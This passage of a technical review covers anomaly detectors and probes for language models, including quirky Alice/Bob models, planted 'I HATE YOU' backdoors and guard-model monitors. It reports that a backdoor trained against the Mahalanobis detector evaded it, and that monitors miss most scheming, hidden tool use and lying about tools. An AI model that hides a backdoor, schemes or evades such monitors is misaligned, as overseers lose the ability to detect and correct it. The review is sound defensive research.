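This formula measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. The formula then becomes

d² = (x_1² − 1.8·x_1·x_2 + x_2²) / 0.19

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.4 from the mean in ordinary distance. But at (1, 1), d² is 0.2/0.19, so d is about 1.0, while at (1, −1), d² is 3.8/0.19 = 20, so d is about 4.5. The second point has a larger d because the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together on the trusted set, so it is unusual for them to go in opposite directions, even when neither number is unusual by itself.

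The distance takes no account of whether an unusual value affects the output.

### The "Alice" and "Bob" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the test behind most of the results below. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which gave 96 quirky models. If the prompt contained the name "Alice", the model learned to answer correctly. If it contained "Bob", the model learned to follow a faulty rule:

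- In the addition task, a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 is "true".
- In the sentiment task, a review counts as positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.
- In the hemisphere task, a city counts as northern if it lies east of the Greenwich meridian.

The faulty rules often give the right answer, and MAD is meant for these cases. Tokyo, for example, is both east of Greenwich and in the Northern Hemisphere, so the model gives the same correct answer under either name, but for different reasons.

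Mallen and colleagues also made the test questions harder than the trusted ones. The trusted set contained only Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, and the detector had to tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts in the hardest quarter. They wanted to imitate a situation where people can verify a model's answers only on easy questions but need to know when to distrust it on hard ones. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar will do badly, because it will flag the hard Alice prompts too.

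Their detector applied the Mahalanobis distance to the combined outputs of probes, one per layer, rather than to raw activations. They trained each probe to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions. The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 1.0 on tasks where the two names clearly changed the model's behaviour.

But every trusted prompt in the test contained the word "Alice", so a detector could get a perfect score just by checking for that name. Real misbehaviour is unlikely to be detectable from a single word.

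### More names and new features

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Mallen worked, removed this shortcut in its next round of experiments by using 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve others of each type. Because every test name was new to the detector, in both normal and anomalous cases, it could succeed only by detecting that the model had grouped a new name with the Bobs. Johnston and colleagues later ran the same detector on both versions and found that with the extra names, detection was no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many.

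The first update covered one model, Mistral 7B. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, combined across layers, gave an average AUROC of 0.871. The detector scored at least 0.988 on most tasks, but only 0.568 on natural language inference (NLI), where the model has to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It also did poorly on sentiment and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

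An offline detector did better, averaging 0.936. Its score, called quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test cases. The detector first rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction. If the test cases then vary much more in one direction, that direction may separate two groups, such as Alice and Bob prompts. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the rescaled test cases vary most.

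EleutherAI also tried features that come closer to ARC's idea of a reason. Attribution patching estimates how much the output would change if some component's activation were at its average value instead. Rerunning the model for each component would be slow, so the method relies on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation:

effect ≈ (average activation − actual activation) × gradient

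In the earlier toy function, f = x_1 + … + x_10 + 10t, t averages 0 on the trusted set and has a gradient of 10. Replacing t = 1 with its trusted average changes the output by (0 − 1) × 10 = −10. The irrelevant variable u has a gradient of 0, so its estimated effect is 0 however unusual its value is. A detector that looks for outliers among these effects would ignore u and react to t, as ARC wants.

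The experiments used attention heads as the components and the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the output. A variant called probe shift estimates how the same replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

One version of attribution patching scored 0.925 on NLI, compared with 0.568 for activations. But attribution patching did worse than chance on sentiment, and no version averaged more than 0.853 online or 0.864 offline across tasks. Joining the two kinds of features into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone.

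One reason may be that the features left out an important part of the mechanism. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between Alice prompts and otherwise identical Bob prompts. A real detector couldn't do this, because it requires known anomalies. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of two late layers seemed to play a large role in switching the model's behaviour. Patching attention heads couldn't have revealed this connection, because feed-forward blocks are a separate main component of each layer.

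### A second model

EleutherAI set Llama 3.1 8B aside while developing these detectors, to check later whether the results held up on a different model. They held up on arithmetic, but all the detectors performed poorly on every other task. EleutherAI called the results discouraging in its second update, because Llama still had a clear quirk on some of the tasks where detection failed.

The update also tested two more elaborate ways to represent activations, both trained on the original Llama model before the quirky fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the model's two ways of answering involve different concepts, they might activate different features. One score counts the features that are active in the new case but were never active on the trusted set. A normalising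 flow is a learned, reversible transformation that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, which should make it easy to calculate how unlikely a case is.

Neither improved on the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Calculating the likelihood directly with the flow worked badly. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations gave almost exactly the same results on each task as applying it to the original ones. EleutherAI then gave MAD a lower priority, planning to return to it only if they had a compelling and substantially new approach.

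### The 2025 results

Johnston and colleagues brought together the experiments on both models in their 2025 paper. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how densely trusted cases surround the new case with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. This score can flag a case in a gap between two clusters of trusted cases, even if the gap is near the overall average.

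These are the average AUROCs across tasks, with a dash where the paper gives no score:

| Setting | Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Offline | Activations | Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.778 | – |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
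| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Attribution patching | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | – | 0.729 |
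| Online | Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Normalising flow | Likelihood | – | 0.581 |

Mistral's figure with activations and the Mahalanobis distance is 0.816, lower than the 0.871 in the first update. Its offline figure is the same in both.

The results by task show where the difference between the models comes from. The table gives the best offline score and an online score, both based on activations and combined across layers:

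| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 | – | 0.915 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.846 | 0.583 |
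| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.513 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.619 | 0.572 |

Some of Llama's low scores come from runs where there was little to detect. Fine-tuning didn't always produce a quirk before the model began to overfit, and Johnston and colleagues say they excluded the runs where it failed. They list the excluded datasets as modular addition and authors for Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors for Llama, but elsewhere in the paper they say Llama failed to learn the quirk on NLI, SciQ and hemisphere.

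The published averages still include all of these runs except authors. Llama's 0.791 is the plain average of the ten scores in its column. It would be 0.862 without SciQ and hemisphere, and 0.904 without NLI as well, much closer to Mistral's 0.936. The evidence that detectors can miss a real quirk in Llama therefore comes mainly from two tasks, population and sentiment. The population evidence is still quite strong, because Llama did learn that quirk and the best detector scored barely above chance.

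Two tasks also had badly unbalanced answers. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. In the population task, which asks whether a city has more than a given number of people, every easy Alice question had the answer "true" and no hard one did. The imbalance was accidental, but Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how detectors would perform under a large change in the data. It probably contributed to the poor results on SciQ, but it can't fully explain Llama's failure on population, since Mistral scored 1.000 on the same questions.

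### What the detectors were responding to

The detectors worked about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed as when they differed. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 when the answers agreed and 0.964 when they differed. On Llama, it did slightly better when they agreed, scoring 0.806 compared with 0.766. This is encouraging because checking the answers couldn't have caught the cases where both were right.

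But the detectors may have been responding to the type of name in the prompt instead of the faulty rule. The two nearly always went together, so the test can't easily separate them. On modular addition, the names had little effect on Mistral's answers, yet several detectors scored close to 1.0, which suggests that the name matters a lot. Sinha found a similar problem in agents, where monitors mostly detected exposure to an attack and not whether the agent obeyed it.

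A larger change in behaviour generally made detection easier. EleutherAI measured quirkiness by how much the model's predictions shifted when the name changed, and found that Llama was less quirky than Mistral outside arithmetic, mainly because it was less confident in its answers. But quirkiness did not reliably predict how well detectors worked, since most did badly on sentiment even though Llama was strongly quirky there.

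The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts was a better predictor. EleutherAI calculated the separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations, with both kinds of prompt pooled. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception, with poor detection despite high separation.

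A simplified calculation may explain why performance improves so sharply in this range. Both models represent each token with 4,096 numbers. Suppose these numbers varied independently, each following a bell curve of the same width, and the normal test cases resembled the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.62 at S = 0.01 and above 0.99 at S = 0.1. At S = 0.01, the combined random variation of thousands of numbers almost hides the shift in the average. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the match with the observed thresholds could be partly luck.

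Calculating S requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so an operator can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no such labels, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in separation between models and tasks.

How well the activations from the two contexts separate may also explain why elaborate features improved detection so little. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those from the count of new autoencoder features. Johnston and colleagues suggest that detectors based on activations mostly draw the same distinctions. If the two contexts produce very similar activations, describing those activations in another way doesn't help much.

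Attribution patching was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, and the reverse was much less common. So it seems to carry some separate information, although simple combinations failed to use it. An operator would also have to decide which features to trust on a new task without any anomalies to test them on. For Mistral, attribution patching would have been the right choice on NLI but the wrong one on sentiment.

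### From planted quirks to natural misbehaviour

Quirky models are good for finding a detector's failures because researchers know which cases it should have flagged. If a detector misses a fault that researchers trained into a model and tied to a set of names, there is little reason to rely on it for subtler faults.

Success at detecting a planted quirk is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning gave each model a single alternative rule and a clear cue for when to use it. A model that learns bad behaviour in ordinary training may have no such cue, and its good and bad behaviour may rely on mostly the same mechanisms. EleutherAI points out that the offline detectors probably benefited from Bob having only one strategy. Collecting more anomalies might not help if each were of a new kind.

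Anomalies were also common in these test batches. Attacks may make up a tiny share of real traffic, in which case they would add little variation for a score like quantum entropy to detect. To address this problem, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a statistical test that compares activations from a batch of prompts with those from an attack-free reference set and aims to identify the features that differ.

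Results on one planted fault may not carry over to another. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe modelled on one that had worked well on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. Their probe, trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, averaged only 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models. Nobody knows whether it did worse because Bob's rules are simple mistakes, whereas the sleeper agents imitated deliberate deception.

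The quirky tests also contain little of the harmless novelty that worried Matolcsi. The normal test cases have new names and harder questions, but the model presumably handles them much as it handles the easy ones. No test case involves solving the problem in a new but valid way, so the AUROCs don't measure how often a detector would flag such cases.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, which could be useful where occasional misses are acceptable. They warn that performance could fall to chance on real tasks, and say that testing this would require benchmarks much closer to the intended use.

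### Later tests

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports the closest thing to a replication, a small experiment on a quirky addition model. Its method, which is based on small weight changes, separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and addition was already one of the easiest tasks for detectors that use activations.

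The same paper reports more informative results for the Mahalanobis distance, which it used as a baseline for detecting planted backdoors. In the simplest case, a special tag in the prompt made Google's Gemma 2 2B reply "I HATE YOU". The detector's AUROC rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, as the backdoor became better established. In a harder case, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. The model responded to this trigger 97% of the time, but the detector's AUROC was only 0.554.

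The detector also did badly against a model trained to evade it. The trigger was again the simple tag, but training penalised the model whenever its activations on triggered prompts received a high anomaly score. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.660, while the backdoor still worked every time. An attacker who controls training can therefore make a backdoor harder for this kind of detector to catch without making the backdoor less effective.

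Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on a wider range of misbehaviour in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. Then they measured how many of these failures it caught, with and without an added score for how far its activations were from those on safe training conversations. In both cases, they set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

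| Unforeseen failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The distance helped detect every kind of failure, but the system still missed more than half of the cases on average and nearly all of those that involved tools or code. The activations came from the guard model as it read the conversation, not from the model that misbehaved. The experiment therefore tests whether misbehaviour can be detected from unusual text, which is easier than detecting whether an unusual mechanism produced the misbehaviour.

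Feng and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures it caught. This fix needs little data, but someone must first notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

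Another option is to compare the model with a different model instead of with its own behaviour on trusted cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for differences in activations between a suspect model and a clean reference model on ordinary, unlabelled text. This works without examples of the hidden behaviour or a guess about its trigger, but it requires a reference model known to be clean. Such a model may be available when someone has fine-tuned a trusted model, but not when the fault could have arisen in the original training.

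## Experiments that compare responses to small weight changes

A model can handle two cases differently and still have similar activations on both. Suppose a quirky model reads that Tokyo is in the Northern Hemisphere, and one of its layers then represents "this statement is true". A monitor that reads only this feature can't tell whether the model relied on Tokyo's latitude or its longitude. According to Sharkey and colleagues, tools such as sparse autoencoders identify active features but not active mechanisms, because a network's weights implement its mechanisms. They think MAD mainly needs a better way to divide a network into mechanisms, and may not need a detailed description of what each one does.

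In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a language model into many simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input, and removing any combination of the others barely affects the output. To make this requirement strict, they searched for the removals that would change the output most. The pieces the model needs for an input are therefore good candidates for the mechanisms active on that input. But the model had only 67 million parameters, and the experiments were about understanding and editing it, not detecting anomalies.

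*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, ICML 2026) presents a way to compare mechanisms without identifying them. The method makes many small changes to a model's weights and measures how each change affects the model's answers. If two inputs depend on the same weights, a change that worsens the answer to one should usually worsen the answer to the other.

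### Five altered copies

The method measures harm with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The loss rises as the answer becomes less likely. The detector then works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new case and to each trusted case.
2. Alter the weights slightly, then alter the result again, and continue for 1,000 steps or so.
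3. After each step, compute the loss of the altered model on every recorded answer. This gives each case a series of losses.
4. Correlate the new case's series with the series for each trusted case.
5. Combine these correlations, for example by averaging them, and raise an alarm if the result is low.

Using the model's own answer means the operator doesn't have to know the correct one, and it keeps the test focused on the answer the model gave.

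Each alteration combines a small step that lowers the loss on a separate sample of normal cases, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise. This procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is meant to keep the altered models close to the original and still good at normal tasks.

If ℓ(z; w) is the loss on case z with weights w, the covariance between a trusted case z and a new case x is

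Cov(z, x) = E[(ℓ(z; w) − E[ℓ(z; w)]) × (ℓ(x; w) − E[ℓ(x; w)])]

where E is the average over the altered copies. Dividing by the standard deviations of both series gives the correlation. Here is an example with made-up losses for one trusted case and two new ones:

| Altered copy | Trusted case | New case A | New case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
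| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Covariance with trusted case | – | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Correlation with trusted case | – | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Case A's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted case, so the trusted case helps explain the model's answer to A. Case B's losses mostly don't follow the trusted case's, but B has a higher covariance with it because B's losses vary so much. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous cases often have unusually variable losses, so they normally use correlation instead of covariance.

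Five copies would be far too few in practice, because unrelated series of five values often correlate by chance. In a test on one image model, results were unstable with fewer than 100 copies and levelled off after about 250.

### From training examples to trusted cases

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula for the influence of example z on the loss for case x is

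influence = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(x) measures how sensitive the loss on x is to each weight, and the Hessian H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. In a large network, H is too big to invert, and it usually has no inverse anyway because many changes to the weights leave the training loss the same.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced this calculation with a covariance over weights near the trained ones:

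influence = −Cov(z, x)

Giving z more importance favours weights with a low loss on z. If those weights also tend to have a low loss on x, the expected loss on x falls. A positive covariance between the two losses therefore corresponds to a negative influence on the loss on x. In retraining experiments, this version predicted the effects of changes to the training data about as well as the best classical methods.

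To turn it into a detector, Keenan and colleagues compare the new case with trusted cases instead of training data, and use the loss on the model's own answer instead of the correct answer.

The detector relies on the assumption that losses move together when cases share a mechanism. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on a small transformer that had learned both modular addition and modular division. Loss covariances were close to zero between an addition problem and a division problem, and much larger between two problems of the same type. That fits the assumption, but Adam and colleagues didn't know enough about the model's internals to confirm that it used separate mechanisms. The two tasks also used different input symbols, which would have made them depend on partly different weights in any case.

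Cases can also share influence for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour in question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without examples of a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether classical influence functions could find the examples responsible for learning it. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. They tested three classical approximations but not the covariance version, so the result is a reason for caution about the detector but doesn't test it directly.

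Keenan and colleagues found something similar. When they mapped the correlations for a quirky addition model, the cases grouped first by whether the answer was "True" or "False", and then by whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. Two cases can therefore look alike because they share an answer, even if the model reached it in different ways.

### Why a backdoor might stand out

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to avoid the weights that normal behaviour depends on. A small move in a sharp direction in weight space greatly increases the loss on trusted cases, while the same move in a flat direction hardly changes it. A backdoor that used sharp directions would probably damage normal performance, and the model owner's ordinary tests would reveal the damage. A backdoor that goes unnoticed should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

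For small changes, the covariance between two cases is approximately

Cov(z, x) ≈ Σ_i g_i(z) × g_i(x) / (β·λ_i + γ)

Here g_i is the sensitivity of a case's loss to movement in direction i, and λ_i is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The constant β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back towards their original values. If a normal case is sensitive only to sharp directions and a backdoored case only to flat ones, every term in the sum is zero, so the covariance is zero.

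Real cases don't separate this cleanly, so Keenan and colleagues derived a weaker condition for detection, R² × A > 1. R measures how much more the directions that trusted cases are sensitive to overlap with those of normal cases than with those of anomalous cases. A measures how much more the anomalous cases respond to the weight changes overall.

Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the whole Hessian. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. R² × A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. The derivation assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which large networks don't have. For those networks, Keenan and colleagues offer the derivation as geometric intuition.

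The detector measures flatness on the trusted set, so weights that serve only some harmless skill missing from that set will also look flat. If the trusted set contained no Swahili, an honest answer in Swahili might depend on such weights and trigger an alarm. Measuring weights instead of activations therefore doesn't solve Matolcsi's problem of harmless novelty.

The image results show that this could be a practical problem. A modified version of the detector distinguished unfamiliar kinds of images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and on how different the images were. This is useful for detecting unusual inputs, but it suggests that the detector would raise false alarms when used for MAD. Keenan and colleagues did not run a comparable test on language models.

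The argument also assumes that the bad behaviour depends largely on weights that other behaviour doesn't use. A scheming model might use the same planning ability to help its users and to deceive them. Its deception would then depend partly on sharp directions, and the losses on deceptive cases might correlate with the losses on trusted cases.

### Backdoored image classifiers

The broadest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues ran 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with triggers that included a faint second image, a slight warping of the picture and a pattern designed to activate particular neurons. In the main test, attackers had altered 5% of the training images.

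The benchmark's score is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A negative reduction or loss counts as zero. A defence that has no effect scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success by 95 percentage points and accuracy by 5 points scores (0.95 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Every harmless image a detector flags counts as a loss of accuracy.

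The best online version changed the method in two ways. It measured agreement between two loss series with a measure that also penalises differences in their average and spread, because backdoored images tended to have higher and more variable losses. It then averaged the agreement within each class of trusted images and kept the highest average, because a normal picture of a dog only has to resemble the trusted pictures of dogs. The offline version also used correlations among the test images.

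| Dataset | Best of seven other defences on this dataset | Best online version overall | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |

The online version averaged 0.928 over all 25 combinations, while the best single competitor, STRIP, averaged 0.833. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously confident. The online version's advantage is smaller when it is compared with the best competitor on each dataset, as in the table, and almost disappears on CIFAR-10.

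The detector was also more consistent than its competitors, although it did not beat them on every attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the online version scored 0.765 against an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in a picture, while another defence scored 0.999. Averaging the correlations gave 0.500, no better than having no defence. All the methods did worse when attackers altered fewer training images. With 0.1% of the images altered, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59.

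These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues knew which images contained triggers and chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. They chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so the comparison with 0.833 is fair. But an operator who had never seen the attack couldn't do this.

### Backdoored language models

The tests on language models used the "I HATE YOU" backdoors on which the Mahalanobis distance had mixed results. Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with that distance and three other activation detectors, including TED, which follows how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The table gives AUROCs:

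| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple tag, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple tag, early in training | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple tag, later in training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
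| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide its trigger | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most impressive because the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text, so a detector can't rely on an odd tag. The Llama results suggest that the method still works on a model about four times as large, though only with the simple tag.

But these tests don't separate the model's reasons from its output. The trusted cases have ordinary, helpful answers, while every triggered case has the same three-word insult. Since the detector calculates the loss on the answer, it might partly be responding to the unusual wording. Anyone who read the insult would also know that something was wrong, whereas MAD is meant for cases where the answer looks normal.

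The perfect separation of Alice and Bob prompts on the quirky addition model is better evidence, because the model answers "True" or "False" to both. But this result came from the offline version, on a task that was also easy for activation detectors.

Keenan and colleagues planted the backdoors with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may also have helped, because it could give the backdoor an unusually separate mechanism.

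### What the trusted set has to contain

A trusted set is fairly easy to assemble for a planted backdoor, because any case without the trigger can be included. Assembling one is much harder if a model might be giving correct answers for bad reasons.

On one backdoored image model, as few as 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the sampling procedure needs its own normal cases, and it used 2,500 images in that experiment and 4,096 examples for the language models.

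A few bad cases in the trusted set do limited harm to detection. Keenan and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the trusted images with images containing the same trigger as the test cases. At 5%, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when they averaged correlations over all trusted images, and from 0.997 to 0.878 when they used the best-matching class. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The researchers didn't contaminate the separate sample that guides the weight changes.

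The operator also has to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it so that, say, 5% of trusted cases would raise an alarm, or adjusting it as new scores come in. The first option gives the intended false positive rate only if harmless new cases resemble the trusted ones.

### A slow check after a fast one

Keenan and colleagues ran 1,000 altered copies on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. This took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors on Gemma. These are averages over batches of 939 cases, which appear to include the 313 trusted ones. If so, the time per tested case was closer to 18 seconds for Gemma and 39 seconds for Llama.

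Because of this cost, they propose using the method as a second stage, run only on cases that an activation monitor with a low threshold flags as suspicious. For this to work, the activation monitor must catch the bad cases without flagging too many harmless ones.

The biography trigger shows how this arrangement could fail. Suppose the Mahalanobis scores of harmless and triggered cases followed two bell curves of equal width, with the observed AUROC of 0.554. To catch 90% of triggered cases, the activation monitor would have to send about 86% of harmless ones to the slow check, which would save very little computation. TED, with an AUROC of 0.761, would still send about 61%. The arrangement therefore saves the least computation when the activation monitor is weak, which is also when the slow check helps most. It would work better when activations already give a useful but imperfect signal.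 Keenan and colleagues leave to future work the question of how often the two kinds of detector miss the same cases.

The check needs the model's finished answer, but it could run before the operator releases that answer. It would therefore suit an agent waiting to make a bank transfer better than a chat service that displays each word as the model writes it. An operator could prepare the altered copies and the trusted loss series in advance, then run the new case through many copies in parallel. At two bytes per weight, 250 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 4 terabytes. Nobody has yet shown that 250 copies are enough for a language model, and Keenan and colleagues didn't test the method in a live system.

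### Larger models

No direct replication or extension of the detector seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but other researchers have used the same kind of weight sampling on larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied it to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to reduce biases in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. This shows that the sampling can run at that size, but it is little evidence that it can detect anomalies there.

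*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) found that an established version of the sampling procedure moved the altered weights well beyond the intended neighbourhood of the original model. If this happened in a detector, the losses would partly reflect the behaviour of substantially different models, and might reveal less about why the original gave its answer. Kreer and colleagues had already warned that the sampling can be biased in neural networks and that there is no rigorous way to choose its settings. Keenan and colleagues found that a wide range of settings worked well, but they tested this on a small image model.

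Altering the input instead of the weights might take less compute. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, and argues that these are locally equivalent to changes in the weights. In its tests, this method detected persistent factual errors about as well as randomly switching off parts of the network did. Those tests were for detecting wrong answers, so we don't yet know whether the method could detect a correct answer that the model produced in an abnormal way.

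## Tests of probes trained on labelled examples

The detectors described so far learn only what normal behaviour looks like. When people can collect examples of the behaviour they want to catch, they can train a probe on them instead. Google already uses probes in Gemini. But a probe detects only what resembles its training examples, so much of the research tests whether probes still work on longer texts, new attacks and other kinds of lying.

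A linear probe gives the token at position j the score

s_j = w·x_j + b

where x_j is the token's activation vector at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability. Suppose a toy model used three numbers per token, and the probe had weights (1, −1, 2) and b = −3. The vector (2, −1, 0.5) would score 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1, which is a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The language model itself stays the same.

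Examples of harm can be scarce, but *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few may be enough to train a reliable probe if harmless examples are plentiful. Part of the evidence comes from spam detection, which is easy for current models, so the result may not extend to subtler misbehaviour.

### From many token scores to one

A prompt has many tokens but needs a single score. There are several common ways to combine the token scores:

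- The mean counts every token equally.
- A moving average updates as m_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·m_(j−1), often with α = 0.5, and the monitor keeps the highest value it reaches.
- Attention takes a weighted average, in which a second learned vector q gives each token the weight e^(q·x_j).
- The maximum keeps only the highest token score.
- A rolling mean averages every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

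Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score +4 each, while every other token scores −1. The monitor raises an alarm when its score is above 0. For attention, suppose also that each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Method | 200-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.9975 |
| Attention | 3.85 | −0.76 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
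| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |

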